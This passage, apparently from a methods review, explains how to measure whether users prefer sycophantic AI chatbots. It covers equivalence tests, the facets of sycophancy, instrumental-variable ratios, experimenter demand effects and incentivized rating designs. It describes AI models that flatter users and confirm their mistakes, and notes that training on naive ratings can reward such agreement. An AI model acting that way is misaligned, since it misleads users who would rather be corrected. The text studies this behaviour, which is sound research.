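The difference between the sycophantic and unmodified versions was not significant, but that alone doesn't show that users liked them equally. An ordinary significance test measures how unusual the data would be if the true difference were zero. A small study will often produce a nonsignificant result even if the true difference is large enough to matter.

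A confidence interval would be more informative, but Naveed and Fain did not publish one for this comparison. The study had about 50 people per version, and the 95% intervals for its other satisfaction comparisons extend about 0.28 points either side of the estimate. If this interval is equally wide, it runs from about −0.40 to 0.16 for hard-sycophantic minus unmodified. The hard-sycophantic prompt may have made users noticeably less satisfied or slightly more satisfied, but a gain as large as 0.36 looks unlikely.

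To show that two versions are equivalent, a researcher needs a test that starts from the opposite assumption, that the versions differ by at least some margin. The researcher sets this margin at the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that the first version is better by the margin or more, and the other against the possibility that it is worse by the margin or more. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the true difference is smaller than the margin. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between minus the margin and plus the margin.

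On the same rough assumptions, the 90% interval for satisfaction runs from about −0.36 to 0.11, which fits within a margin of 0.4 points but not 0.2. But 0.4 points is more than half of the drop in satisfaction that the objective prompt caused, and few developers would call such a difference negligible. The study would have needed roughly four times as many people to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 0.2 points if users in fact liked the two versions equally.

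The writing experiment gives a much more informative null result. Another language model graded the final emails from 0 to 5, and the adjusted scores for the three prompted versions each differed from the unmodified version's by less than 0.05 points. The widest 95% interval ran from −0.12 to 0.20. So the version people used probably changed the quality of their emails by less than a quarter of a point, at least as the automated grader measured it.

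A researcher can make equivalence too easy to find by choosing a wide margin. Batista and Griffiths (2026) used equivalence tests in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, but their experiment was on learning, not preference. They asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and how sure they were of it, and between rounds GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. One version of the model had instructions to pick sequences that fitted the participant's guess, another gave random even numbers, and an unmodified version had no instructions about which sequences to pick.

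| | Found the rule | Change in confidence, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Unmodified | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

As in the study by Naveed and Fain, the unmodified model gave results close to the version designed to confirm what users already thought. If the unmodified model had been the only control, confirming people's guesses would have looked harmless. The comparison with random numbers shows how much both versions hindered people.

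Batista and Griffiths ran exploratory equivalence tests with a margin of half a standard deviation of the unmodified group's results. For confidence, the margin was 11.3 points, and the 4.1-point difference between the confirming and unmodified versions passed the test. For finding the rule, the margin was 11.9 percentage points, and the difference passed because its 90% interval, from −3.4 to 8.2, lay inside that margin. However, only 5.9% of one group found the rule, so a rate of 17%, nearly three times as high, would count as equivalent under this margin. Half a standard deviation is a common rule of thumb for a medium effect, but it was too generous for such a rare outcome. The evidence that the two versions had similar effects on confidence is better, though even there the margin was twice the unmodified model's own effect.

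### Checking each part of the trait

Naveed and Fain's benchmark results also show why a manipulation check should measure more than one aspect of sycophancy. The soft and hard versions had almost the same validation rate, at 94.31% and 94.32%. But the hard version more often accepted the user's framing, cleared both sides of a dispute and gave up a correct answer. The unmodified version was the most sycophantic of the four on another benchmark, which measured how much more positive the model's feedback became when users said they liked the work.

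Validation hardly varied between the soft and hard versions, so the small difference in satisfaction between them, about 0.05 points, is almost no evidence about the effect of validation. It might be evidence about the effect of giving way under pressure, if participants pressed the model. Many probably never did, because their discussions of a four-day week averaged only 3.4 exchanges.

Benchmarks measure how a prompt changes the model's answers to the benchmark's own questions, not how much sycophancy the 200 participants encountered. Researchers can measure that by scoring the conversations from the experiment itself. It also helps to test something the prompts shouldn't change. Naveed and Fain used a general-knowledge test, on which all four versions scored between 53% and 54.3%. The prompts had not damaged the model's basic knowledge, so the differences under pushback came from how it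 responded to users.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* provides a way to score conversations. Its developers began with 30 statements about a chatbot and reduced them to eight, which fall into three groups, or facets:

- Uncritical agreement has three items, on whether the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, disagreed with it or questioned the user's assumptions. The last two count in reverse.
- Obsequiousness also has three items, which cover excessive flattery, eagerness to please and trying to get into the user's good graces.
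- Excitement has two items, on whether the chatbot was enthusiastic about the conversation and seemed excited to engage with the user.

In two studies, with 291 and 295 people, each participant read one conversation between a chatbot and someone else, then rated the chatbot on these items and on measures such as trust and whether they would want to use it. The table gives the correlations from each study. A correlation can range from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.

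| | Trust | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | −0.01 and 0.02 | 0.01 and 0.07 |
| Obsequiousness | −0.26 and −0.34 | −0.18 and −0.23 |
| Excitement | 0.24 and 0.25 | 0.29 and 0.32 |
| Total score | −0.08 and −0.11 | −0.01 and −0.01 |

People were less interested in using obsequious chatbots and more interested in using excited ones. The total sycophancy score averages all eight items, so these two relationships largely cancel out, and sycophancy appears unrelated to whether people want to use a chatbot. The total score has a slightly negative relationship with trust, partly because obsequiousness contributes three items and excitement only two. With a different number of items for each facet, the same ratings could have produced a positive relationship.

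These correlations show that a total score can hide a pattern, so an experiment that reports only "more sycophantic" and "less sycophantic" versions may be averaging effects in opposite directions. They do not show that flattery lowers trust. Each participant filled in all the scales, and someone who already distrusts a chatbot may be quicker to call its friendliness eagerness to please. The participants were also onlookers who were not being flattered themselves, like the judges in most rewriting experiments.

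This matters for interpreting any prompt, because prompts change the facets by different amounts. The high- and low-sycophancy chatbots in these studies, for example, differed much more in obsequiousness than in excitement. If obsequiousness puts users off and excitement attracts them, an experiment with those chatbots would mostly measure the effect of obsequiousness. A prompt that added excitement without obsequiousness could get the opposite result, even though both experiments would be described as tests of sycophancy.

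The result also depends on who does the scoring. The scale's developers had three language models rate the full set of 838 conversations from which the human studies drew their examples. The models easily separated the two kinds of chatbot on overall sycophancy. But their ratings of excitement differed by 1.9 to 2.2 points on a five-point scale, while people's differed by about 0.4. The human raters read only a small selection of the conversations, which may account for some of the gap. The models may also have given a generally sycophantic chatbot higher scores on every trait. An automated check would then show that a prompt had changed excitement as much as flattery, even if human readers could hardly see the change in excitement. The validation rates in Naveed and Fain's study also come from an automated judge, GPT-4o, and may have a similar weakness.

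### The effect of a prompt and the effect per unit of sycophancy

Two experiments may find different effects because one prompt changed the model more than the other. Dividing the change in ratings by the change in the trait puts them on the same scale:

effect per unit = (change in mean rating) / (change in mean trait score)

Both changes are differences between the group with the prompt and the group without it. The numerator is the effect of assignment, which randomisation alone is enough to estimate. The whole fraction is the instrumental-variable ratio, which is common in medical trials where some patients don't take the drug they are assigned. If a trial raises the share of people taking a drug by 50 percentage points and their average health score by 2 points, the ratio is 2/0.5, or 4 points for each person who took the drug because of the trial. Similarly, a model may follow a prompt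 in some conversations and ignore it in others.

The ratio equals the effect of the trait only under further assumptions:

- Chance decides who gets the prompt.
- The prompt changes the trait by a clear amount.
- The prompt never makes a conversation less sycophantic than it would otherwise have been.
- The prompt affects ratings only by changing the measured trait. This is called the exclusion restriction.

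If the effect of sycophancy varies between conversations, the ratio is an average that gives the most weight to those the prompt changed most. It is therefore weak evidence about the effect in conversations where the model would have flattered the user anyway.

When the prompt barely changes the trait, dividing the difference in ratings by the difference in the trait can give an impossible result. In Naveed and Fain's study, the hard version scored 0.05 points higher than the soft one for satisfaction and 0.01 percentage points higher for validation. That is 5 rating points per percentage point of validation, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5. Comparing the unmodified version with the objective one gives a more sensible 0.23 points per 10 percentage points, and comparing the hard version with the objective one gives 0.12. These figures are only illustrations, since the validation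 rates come from benchmarks and not from the participants' conversations. But if validation were the only thing that mattered, and mattered equally at every level, the figures should agree apart from chance.

Bundled prompts violate the exclusion restriction. Suppose that each unit of sycophancy adds β points to the rating and each unit of some other trait, such as detail, adds γ points. If the prompt changes sycophancy by ΔS and detail by ΔD, then:

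effect per unit = (β × ΔS + γ × ΔD) / ΔS = β + γ × ΔD/ΔS

The ratio overstates the effect of sycophancy by the last term, which is the effect of the extra detail. Randomising the prompt does not remove this error.

PRISM-X, the comparison of four models described earlier, shows how large the error can be. Fine-tuning raised ratings by about 6.9 points and sycophancy by 0.50 points, and dividing the first by the second gives 13.8 rating points per unit of sycophancy. But fine-tuning also made answers more specific, by 0.46 points, and the same calculation gives 15 rating points per unit of specificity. Each calculation assumes that a single trait caused the whole improvement, so they can't both be right, and probably neither is. In the regression that included all the measured traits, the associations were only 2.25 points for sycophancy and 4.88 for specificity.

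Dividing by the change in the trait can also magnify the error when the model follows only part of the prompt. In the invented chatbot service, sycophancy adds 6 points to the rating of a brief answer and 2 points to that of a detailed one. Suppose the new prompt makes only half of the answers sycophantic, but still raises the share of detailed answers from 20% to 80%, among sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers alike. The mean rating rises by 13.4 points, from 54 to 67.4, with 12 points due to the extra detail and 1.4 due to sycophancy. The share of sycophantic answers rose by 0.5, so the estimated effect is 13.4/0.5, or 26.8 points, when the true effect is between 2 and 6. Dividing by 0.5 correctly doubles the 1.4 points due to sycophancy, but it also doubles the 12 points due to detail.

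Using several prompts can help separate the effects of different traits if the prompts change those traits in different proportions. Suppose that, compared with no prompt, one prompt adds 1 unit of sycophancy and 1 unit of detail and raises ratings by 8 points, while another adds 1 unit of sycophancy and 3 units of detail and raises ratings by 18. The two extra units of detail add 10 points, so each unit of detail adds 5 points and the unit of sycophancy adds 3. To separate more traits, the experimenter needs at least as many prompts as traits. The calculation is correct only if each unit of a trait always adds the same number of points and the prompts change nothing except the traits included in the calculation.

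## Participants who guess what the study is about

Participants know they are in an experiment, so the result can be misleading even if the prompt changes only the flattery in a chatbot's answers. Someone who notices that the chatbot praises everything may guess that the study is about flattery and adjust their rating. This is a demand effect, a change in participants' answers caused by their guess about what the researcher wants or expects. Randomisation doesn't remove it, because the flattery is itself the clue and only one group sees it.

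*On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) made this concern prominent in psychology. Orne's team asked acquaintances for a favour and, when they agreed, told them to do five push-ups. They typically asked "Why?" Others who had agreed to take part in a brief experiment were told to do the same, and they typically asked "Where?" In another test, participants received 2,000 sheets of random digits to add up, with 224 sums on each sheet. They were still working after five and a half hours, when the experimenter gave up.

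These tests were informal, with three or four people in each group, and they show only that participants follow instructions. Orne also argued that participants want the study to succeed. He thought they try to be a "good subject" by working out the study's purpose and behaving in a way that supports the hypothesis, often without being fully aware of it.

### Three steps to a biased rating

A demand effect occurs only if a participant notices what the study is testing, wants to help or resist, and knows which answer would do so.

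Participants can easily guess that a study is about flattery if the chatbot calls every question brilliant, and even more easily if they use both a flattering version and a plain one. Orne observed that even the dullest student who takes a test twice, with some treatment in between, knows that the researcher expects a change. Side-by-side comparisons such as those in PRISM-X also encourage people to look for differences, although the four models in PRISM-X differed in so many ways that no single hypothesis stood out.

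Participants who notice a study's purpose may go along with it, resist it or ignore it. Orne suspected that cues in an experiment have the most influence when they convey the purpose subtly. When the purpose is obvious, people may try so hard to be honest that they bias their answers in the opposite direction. Conspicuous flattery from a chatbot could therefore lower the ratings participants give it.

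Participants may also not know which answer would help the researcher, who might expect people to enjoy flattery or to see through it. A participant who uses only one version doesn't know what the others saw, or whether a rating of 75 is high for this study. Someone who uses both versions can try to help just by rating one above the other.

If the steps are independent of one another, the bias in the measured effect is roughly:

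bias = (share who notice) × (share who help − share who resist) × (share who guess the direction correctly − share who guess it wrongly) × (size of the shift)

A within-subject design can increase the bias at several steps at once, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose each person uses only a flattering chatbot, and 60% notice the study's purpose. Of those who notice, 50% want to help the researchers and 10% want to resist. 70% guess the direction of the hypothesis correctly and 30% guess it wrongly. Those who act on their guess shift their rating by 5 points. The bias is then 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.1) × (0.7 − 0.3) × 5, or about 0.5 points. If each person instead sees both versions of the chatbot, perhaps 90% notice the purpose and 90% of those guess the direction correctly. They can also raise one rating by 5 points and lower the other by 5, which shifts the difference by 10. The bias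 is then 0.9 × (0.5 − 0.1) × (0.9 − 0.1) × 10, or about 2.9 points.

### Telling participants the hypothesis

One way to measure demand effects is to reveal the hypothesis to some participants, chosen at random, and see whether the result changes. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, did this in five online surveys with more than 12,000 people. They repeated five well-known experiments from political science. In one, people chose between two news items, and the hypothesis was that they would prefer a source friendly to their own party. The quantity of interest was a difference between two treatment effects:

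demand effect = (effect among people told the hypothesis) − (effect among people not told)

Participants came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, or from the survey company Qualtrics.

| What researchers told participants | Participants | Change in the treatment effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, a hint or the full hypothesis | 1,395 from Mechanical Turk | No increase |
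| Nothing, or that the effect would be positive or negative | 1,635 from Mechanical Turk | No clear change |
| Nothing, the full hypothesis, or the hypothesis and a $0.25 bonus for confirming it | 1,874 from Mechanical Turk and 7,924 from Qualtrics | None without the bonus; increases of 14 and 5 percentage points with it on Mechanical Turk |

The 14-point increase came from an experiment on whether Americans are less willing to attack a country if it is a democracy. The bonus had no detectable effect on the Qualtrics participants, and the 5-point increase on Mechanical Turk was only borderline significant. But the 14-point increase shows that some people can produce the expected result when they have a reason to.

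The results without a bonus are reassuring about ordinary surveys, but they are weaker evidence about what happens when nearly everyone recognises the hypothesis. When participants were later asked to pick the hypothesis from a list of six or seven, about 33% of those who had received no information chose correctly. In the first survey, stating the hypothesis in full raised that share by only 14 to 19 percentage points. If the effect had been 10 points larger among people who newly recognised the hypothesis, a 19-point increase in recognition would have raised the overall effect by only about 2 points, which is easy to miss.

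The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) similarly objects that Mummolo and Peterson may have found no demand effects because online participants weren't paying attention. Mummolo and Peterson themselves list inattention as one thing that protects surveys from these effects. It would protect a chatbot experiment less, because participants have to read the replies to continue the conversation.

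Other evidence is mixed. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) tested 2,254 people with a game about sharing money, a moral dilemma and an intervention on attitudes to groups. Telling people the hypothesis changed what they thought the study was about, but there was no evidence that it changed their answers. But *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 effects from 52 studies and found that explicit cues moved answers towards the hypothesis by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.89 standard deviations towards the hypothesis to 0.46 away from it, so researchers can't assume it will be small in their own study.

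### Pushing answers up and down

Instead of trying to eliminate demand effects, researchers can deliberately create larger ones and see how far the answers move. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, did this in seven online experiments with about 19,000 people and 11 standard tasks, most of them economic games. They used two kinds of push:

- A weak push told participants that the researchers expected people who saw these instructions to give, invest or work more than they normally would. Others read the same sentence with "less" in place of "more".
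- A strong push told them "You will do us a favor" by doing more, or less, than they normally would.

Participants clearly could adjust their answers. Those pushed towards higher answers and those pushed towards lower ones differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations when the researchers stated an expectation (the weak push) and about 0.6 when they asked for a favour (the strong push). Depending on the task, the difference ranged from near zero to 0.29 for the weak push and from 0.23 to 1.06 for the strong one.

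The method can also put limits on a treatment effect. Let R(S) and R(N) be the mean ratings that a sycophantic and a neutral chatbot would receive if participants ignored the researcher's wishes. Let D(S) and D(N) be the demand effects in the two groups. Then:

observed difference = [R(S) − R(N)] + [D(S) − D(N)]

Participants who guess what a study is about may change their ratings because of that guess, which is called a demand effect. This biases the difference between two groups' ratings only if the effects differ between the groups, because equal effects cancel.

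The researcher now adds four groups, two for each chatbot, and pushes one up and the other down. Call the resulting means R⁺ and R⁻. The key assumption is that the pushes are at least as strong as any natural demand effect, so that the unbiased rating lies between the two pushed ratings:

R⁻(S) ≤ R(S) ≤ R⁺(S)

R⁻(N) ≤ R(N) ≤ R⁺(N)

The effect of sycophancy, R(S) − R(N), is smallest if the sycophantic chatbot's unbiased rating is as low as it could be and the neutral one's is as high as it could be. It is largest in the opposite case:

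lower bound = R⁻(S) − R⁺(N)

upper bound = R⁺(S) − R⁻(N)

Here are some invented mean ratings, from 0 to 100:

| | Pushed down | No push | Pushed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 66 | 70 | 71 |
| Neutral | 61 | 62 | 64 |

Without a push, sycophancy appears to raise ratings by 8 points. The lower bound is 66 − 64, or 2 points, and the upper bound is 71 − 61, or 10 points. Demand effects could therefore account for most, but not all, of the 8 points.

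These bounds ignore sampling error. With 200 people in each group and a standard deviation of 20, each bound has a standard error of 2 points, so the lower bound is not clearly above zero.

A push can also be too strong to be useful. Suppose asking for a favour could move the sycophantic chatbot's rating as low as 60 or as high as 76, and the neutral one's as low as 55 or as high as 70. The bounds on the effect would then be −10 (60 − 70) and 21 (76 − 55), so even its direction would be uncertain.

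De Quidt and colleagues tested whether a bonus increased effort. Participants pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, either for no bonus or for one cent per 100 points. The bonus increased effort by 0.69 standard deviations. The weak pushes gave bounds of 0.67 and 0.75 on this effect, and the strong ones gave 0.23 and 1.21. Even the strong pushes' lower bound was above zero, which shows that the bonus increased effort.

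Researchers who want a single estimate can compare groups pushed in the same direction. In the invented data, the difference is 7 points (71 − 64) between the groups pushed upward and 5 points (66 − 61) between the groups pushed downward. The comparison removes the bias completely only if the push overrides participants' own guesses and both groups respond to it equally.

### When the bounds miss the true effect

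Researchers can't directly check whether the push is strong enough, because they never observe the unbiased rating. Suppose the flattery in the invented experiment is so blatant that participants' guesses raise the sycophantic chatbot's rating from 62 to 70. The downward push lowers it only to 66. If the neutral chatbot's rating of 62 is unbiased, sycophancy has no effect, yet the bounds put the effect between 2 and 10 points.

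De Quidt and colleagues describe this with a model in which participants combine two clues about what the researcher wants, the study itself and the push. Each clue has a reliability, p, between 0 (pure noise) and 1 (certainly right). If the study suggests that the researcher wants high ratings and the push asks for low ones, the participant's belief is:

belief = (p of study − p of push) / (1 − p of study × p of push)

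The participant's belief ranges from −1 (certain that the researcher wants low ratings) to 1 (certain that the researcher wants high ones). If the study's reliability is 0.3 and the push's is 0.5, the belief is about −0.24, so the push has reversed the participant's guess and the lower bound is valid. If conspicuous flattery raises the study's reliability to 0.7, the belief is about 0.31, so the participant still thinks the researcher wants high ratings and the bound is invalid.

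The model also requires that people who resist don't outweigh those who comply. When about 1,000 people repeated a task after being strongly urged to change their responses in a particular direction, about 65% moved in that direction, 30% didn't move and only 5% moved the other way.

To check roughly whether their pushes were large enough, de Quidt and colleagues compared them with five earlier studies of the dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to share with another. Those studies had varied how anonymous the giver was or whether a foreigner was present, and researchers suspected that these changes created demand effects. The changes reduced giving by about 21% on average, compared with 17% for the weak push and 42% for the strong one. Anonymity may affect giving for other reasons, but the comparison suggests that a weak push may be too weak when the cues are strong.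 Using both pushes would be safer when testing a conspicuously flattering chatbot.

### Ways to hide the purpose

Between-subjects assignment is the simplest protection, since each participant sees only one version of the chatbot. It requires more people and doesn't stop participants from noticing extreme flattery. Some researchers now consider within-subject designs safe in surveys. But *repeated measure designs in survey experiments* notes that an influential recommendation from 2021 rests on just six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly professional survey-takers. Those experiments are weak evidence that it is safe to show the same person two chatbots that obviously differ in how much they flatter.

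A cover story tells participants that the study is about something else. Mummolo and Peterson mention a study of racial attitudes that told participants it was about "people and places in the news". A researcher studying sycophancy could say that the study is about how people plan difficult conversations. But participants may not believe the story. One of Orne's participants told him, "Psychologists always lie!" The story can also create a new demand effect. If participants think they are testing a promising product, they may rate both versions generously, and many ratings may reach the top of the scale. Deceiving people also raises ethical concerns, and Mummolo and Peterson think it is often unnecessary.

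Blinding means hiding which version of the chatbot a participant has. It prevents reactions to a model's name or a label such as "supportive", but it can't hide a trait such as flattery, because participants read the chatbot's answers. Drug trials can avoid this problem by using a placebo that looks exactly like the drug. Running the experiment online also helps, because no researcher is present to give hints through tone of voice or facial expression.

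Filler questions about speed, clarity or layout make the important question less conspicuous, but they make the survey longer. Asking participants whether the chatbot was flattering, as a manipulation check, reveals what the study is about, so this question should come after the preference ratings and, in a within-subject study, after all the conversations.

With behavioural outcomes, participants may have to give up money or time to please the researcher, whereas they risk nothing by saying they would use a chatbot again. Incentivized Resume Rating, a method first used with employers, similarly gives participants a reason to report what they really want. But de Quidt and colleagues found that people responded to the pushes about equally whether their choices involved real or hypothetical money. The stakes were small, usually about a dollar. In the key-pressing task, the strong pushes changed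 effort about 3.5 times as much without a bonus as with one, but the weak pushes did not show this pattern.

Researchers can also ask at the end what participants thought the study was about. The answers can reveal that many people in the flattering group guessed the purpose, but they can't show whether this changed anyone's rating. Participants may also hide what they know. Orne describes a "pact of ignorance", in which participants don't want to spoil their contribution by admitting that they guessed, and researchers don't want to lose the data. An open question is better than a list of options, because a list can suggest the answer.

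### Why dropping the people who guessed can create bias

Excluding everyone who guessed the hypothesis may leave the two groups no longer comparable. People guess after they have used the chatbot, and the chatbot affects who guesses.

This invented experiment has no demand effects. The sycophantic and neutral groups each have 200 perceptive people, who dislike obvious flattery, and 200 others, who enjoy it. All the perceptive people in the sycophantic group guess the hypothesis, but nobody does in the neutral group, where nothing seems unusual.

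| | Perceptive people | Others | Everyone | After dropping correct guessers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 54 | 70 | 62 | 70 |
| Neutral | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Difference | −6 | 10 | 2 | 10 |

Excluding the correct guessers raises the estimated effect from 2 points to 10, because it removes people who dislike flattery from the flattered group only. The researcher can't remove similar people from the neutral group, because nothing they said identifies them.

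Comparing the effect between participants who guessed the hypothesis and those who didn't has the same flaw. Orne reports an earlier study in which an effect appeared only among participants who could state the hypothesis. Knowing the hypothesis may have produced the effect, or experiencing the effect may have helped them work it out.

Mummolo and Peterson avoided the problem by dividing people in a second experiment according to whether they had correctly guessed what the first was about. The second treatment couldn't have influenced a guess made before it. Among people who had received no information about the first experiment, the second experiment's effect was 6 percentage points larger for those who had guessed correctly, with a standard error of 4 points. About 38% had guessed correctly, so if demand effects caused the whole difference, they would inflate the average effect by about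 0.38 × 6, or 2.3 points. Mummolo and Peterson then subtracted 3 points from the size of each of 40 effects in earlier survey experiments, and only two lost statistical significance.

A chatbot study could do something similar by having participants guess the purpose of an unrelated task before they use the chatbot. This would identify people who are generally good at guessing. But Mummolo and Peterson found only modest correlations between guessing correctly in one experiment and in another, so this method would miss many of the people who recognise a study of flattery.

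### From surveys and games to chatbots

The experiments that told participants the hypothesis or pushed them toward particular answers used survey questions, vignettes and economic games. None had participants talk to a chatbot and say how much they liked it, so their figures are only a starting point for judging chatbot studies.

In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the sycophantic adviser raised the stated likelihood of return by about 0.3 standard deviations compared with the critical one. De Quidt and colleagues found that weak pushes moved responses by an average of 0.13 standard deviations from lowest to highest. If weak pushes moved each adviser's ratings by that much, with the ordinary rating in the middle, the bounds on the effect would be about 0.17 and 0.43. With the average strong push, they would be about −0.3 and 0.9. A demand effect of the usual size would therefore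 leave the conclusion intact, but one as strong as a direct request for a favour could explain the whole result.

De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, tried to change the results of four standard experiments by pushing the groups being compared in opposite directions. This never eliminated or reversed a real difference, in the laboratory or online, but it could create a false one when the online sample was large. Small differences between two similar chatbots therefore call for more caution than large differences between a flattering adviser and a critical one.

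Demand effects could be larger in chatbot studies than in these experiments, because participants receive many cues over a conversation and a vague question such as "How much did you like it?" leaves more room for adjustment than a choice about money. But it is also less obvious what a researcher studying flattery hopes to find. A participant who assumes that the researcher disapproves of sycophantic AI might rate the flattering version lower to be helpful, and the study would then underestimate how much people like it. Researchers could measure how easily ratings move in a chatbot experiment, whichever way participants guess, by adding one group that is pushed to rate higher and another that is pushed to rate lower.

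## Paying people to report what they prefer

In most of the experiments so far, a rating changed nothing for the person who gave it, and even the prices that participants named in PRISM-X were hypothetical. People have little reason to think hard about an answer that has no consequences, so economists often make what participants receive depend on their answers. Two studies from 2026 apply this idea to chatbots that agree with their users.

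### Crossing agreement with correctness

*The supply and demand of AI sycophancy* (Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran, 2026) is a registered plan for an experiment with 800 US adults from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. No results appear to be public yet.

Each participant answers 40 multiple-choice questions. On 30 of them, they then see an AI's answer, estimate how likely it is to be correct, and rate it from 0 to 5 stars in half-star steps. Half the participants get English and maths questions like those in the SAT, a US college admissions test. The other half get questions that people often get wrong, on political and social matters involving US demographic groups.

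The experiment varies both whether the AI is correct and whether it agrees with the participant, because the two often go together in ordinary votes, such as those re-analyzed in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. In two of that paper's three datasets, preferred answers were only slightly more likely than the others to agree inappropriately, and in the third they were about equally likely. People may have a good reason to prefer the answers that agree with them, but a model trained on their votes may still learn that people prefer agreement in general.

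In this experiment, the AI agrees with the participant if it picks the same option. Each question has one correct option, so the AI must be wrong if it disagrees with a participant who was right or agrees with one who was wrong.

| | AI's answer is correct | AI's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI agrees | Participant was right | Participant was wrong |
| AI disagrees | Participant was wrong | Participant was right, or both were wrong but picked different options |

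An answer that agrees with a mistaken participant is also wrong. The survey software therefore waits for the participant's answer, then picks the AI's answer at random, with probabilities that depend on whether the participant was right. Each participant gets either a more agreeable or a less agreeable AI throughout.

| Participant | AI's answer | More agreeable AI | Less agreeable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
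| Right | Same option (correct) | 75% | 75% |
| Right | Different option (wrong) | 25% | 25% |
| Wrong | Same option (wrong) | 45% | 25% |
| Wrong | Correct option | 44% | 47% |
| Wrong | Another wrong option | 11% | 28% |

If participants are right half the time, the more agreeable AI agrees with them on 60% of questions and the less agreeable one on 50%. The two AIs are almost equally accurate, at 59.5% and 61% respectively.

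The preference for agreement has a different meaning depending on whether the participant was right:

when right = rating(agrees, correct) − rating(disagrees, wrong)

when wrong = rating(agrees, wrong) − rating(disagrees, also wrong)

For participants who were right, the difference includes any value they place on a correct answer, and their ratings alone can't separate that from the value they place on agreement. When participants were wrong, both answers are wrong, so the difference measures agreement with correctness held constant. These participants also rated the correct option, which shows whether they preferred agreement or a correction.

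The explanations vary independently of all this. Each AI answer uses one of ten prewritten templates, with a generic justification for the question, so agreeing answers are not systematically longer or warmer than the others. This avoids much of the bundling that affects system prompts, but it also leaves out praise and eagerness to please, so the experiment studies only one part of sycophancy. If participants think the AI answered without seeing their choice, they may even take a matching answer as a second opinion rather than as agreement with them.

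### Learning the truth before or after rating

A participant who picked option B presumably thinks B is likely to be right, so an AI that also picks B will seem more accurate to them than one that picks C. They could rate the AI that picks B highly because they enjoy agreement, or because they want a correct answer and believe B is correct.

To separate these explanations, Caprini and colleagues tell a random half of the participants the correct answer before they rate the AI and tell the other half afterwards. People who already know the correct answer can't mistake a wrong answer that agrees with them for a right one, so this mistake can't raise their ratings.

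In this invented example, every participant's rating follows the same rule:

rating = 1 + 3 × (believed probability that the AI is correct) + 0.5 if the AI agrees

Participants therefore value a correct answer at 3 stars and agreement at half a star. Those who know the truth put the probability at either 0 or 1.

| Participant | AI's answer | Belief before the truth | Rating before the truth | Rating after the truth |
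|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Same option (correct) | 80% | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Right | Different option (wrong) | 20% | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Wrong | Same option (wrong) | 70% | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Wrong | Correct option | 40% | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Wrong | Another wrong option | 30% | 1.9 | 1.0 |

Before they learn the truth, mistaken participants rate the answer that agrees with them 1.7 stars above the other wrong answer. After they learn it, the difference is 0.5 stars, which is how much they like agreement itself. The other 1.2 stars, or 3 × (0.7 − 0.3), came from their belief that the agreeing answer was more likely to be correct.

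Timing also reverses whether mistaken participants prefer agreement or correction. They rate the agreeing answer 1.4 stars higher than the correction before they learn the truth, and 2.5 stars lower afterwards. A developer who trained a model on the earlier ratings would reward it for confirming mistakes that these users would rather it corrected. Caprini and colleagues consider the earlier ratings closer to how people judge AI answers in practice, but plan to estimate people's actual preferences from the later ones.

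This interpretation assumes that learning the truth changes only what people believe about the AI's accuracy, but it may also change how they feel. Someone who has just found out they were wrong might be comforted by an AI that made the same mistake, or annoyed that it failed to warn them. Either reaction would become part of the measured taste for agreement.

### Why a simple comparison fails

Random assignment doesn't justify comparing all the agreeing answers with all the disagreeing ones, because the probability of agreement depends on whether the participant was right. Everyone in the invented example values agreement at exactly half a star, but this comparison gives larger differences. Suppose again that participants are right half the time, and take only the ratings they gave after learning the truth. Agreeing answers from the more agreeable AI average 3.4 stars and disagreeing ones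 2.7, a difference of 0.7. For the less agreeable AI, the averages are 3.8 and 2.4, a difference of 1.3.

The differences are too large because agreeing answers are more often correct. With the less agreeable AI, 75% of agreeing answers are correct, compared with 47% of disagreeing ones. With the more agreeable AI, the figures are 62.5% and 55%. Agreement looks more popular when it comes from the less agreeable AI because its agreement is a better sign that the answer is correct.

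A researcher can avoid this by comparing answers only among participants who used the same AI and were either all correct or all incorrect. Within each of these groups, what the AI says depends only on chance. People who know an answer may differ in many ways from people who don't, but those differences can't affect a comparison within one group.

### Giving people a reason to rate honestly

Nobody can check whether a rating is honest, so an experimenter can't pay for honest ratings directly. In *Incentivized Resume Rating*, Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2019) gave employers another reason to rate honestly. They asked 72 recruiters to rate 40 résumés each, and told them the résumés were invented. In return, each recruiter received the résumés of ten real students, matched to the preferences revealed by the recruiter's ratings, so a recruiter who rated carelessly would get less suitable candidates.

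The method also separates reasons that a simple choice would combine. An employer may not call a candidate back because of a lack of interest, or because a good candidate seems unlikely to take the job. Kessler and colleagues therefore asked recruiters how interested they would be in each candidate if the candidate would accept, and separately how likely the candidate was to accept. On average, recruiters were no less interested in female or minority candidates than in white men, but they rated these candidates about 0.2 points less likely to accept, on a ten-point scale. Randomising the names on the résumés could not have separated interest from expectations, because a name changes both. An AI's agreement similarly changes both how pleasant its answer is and how accurate it seems.

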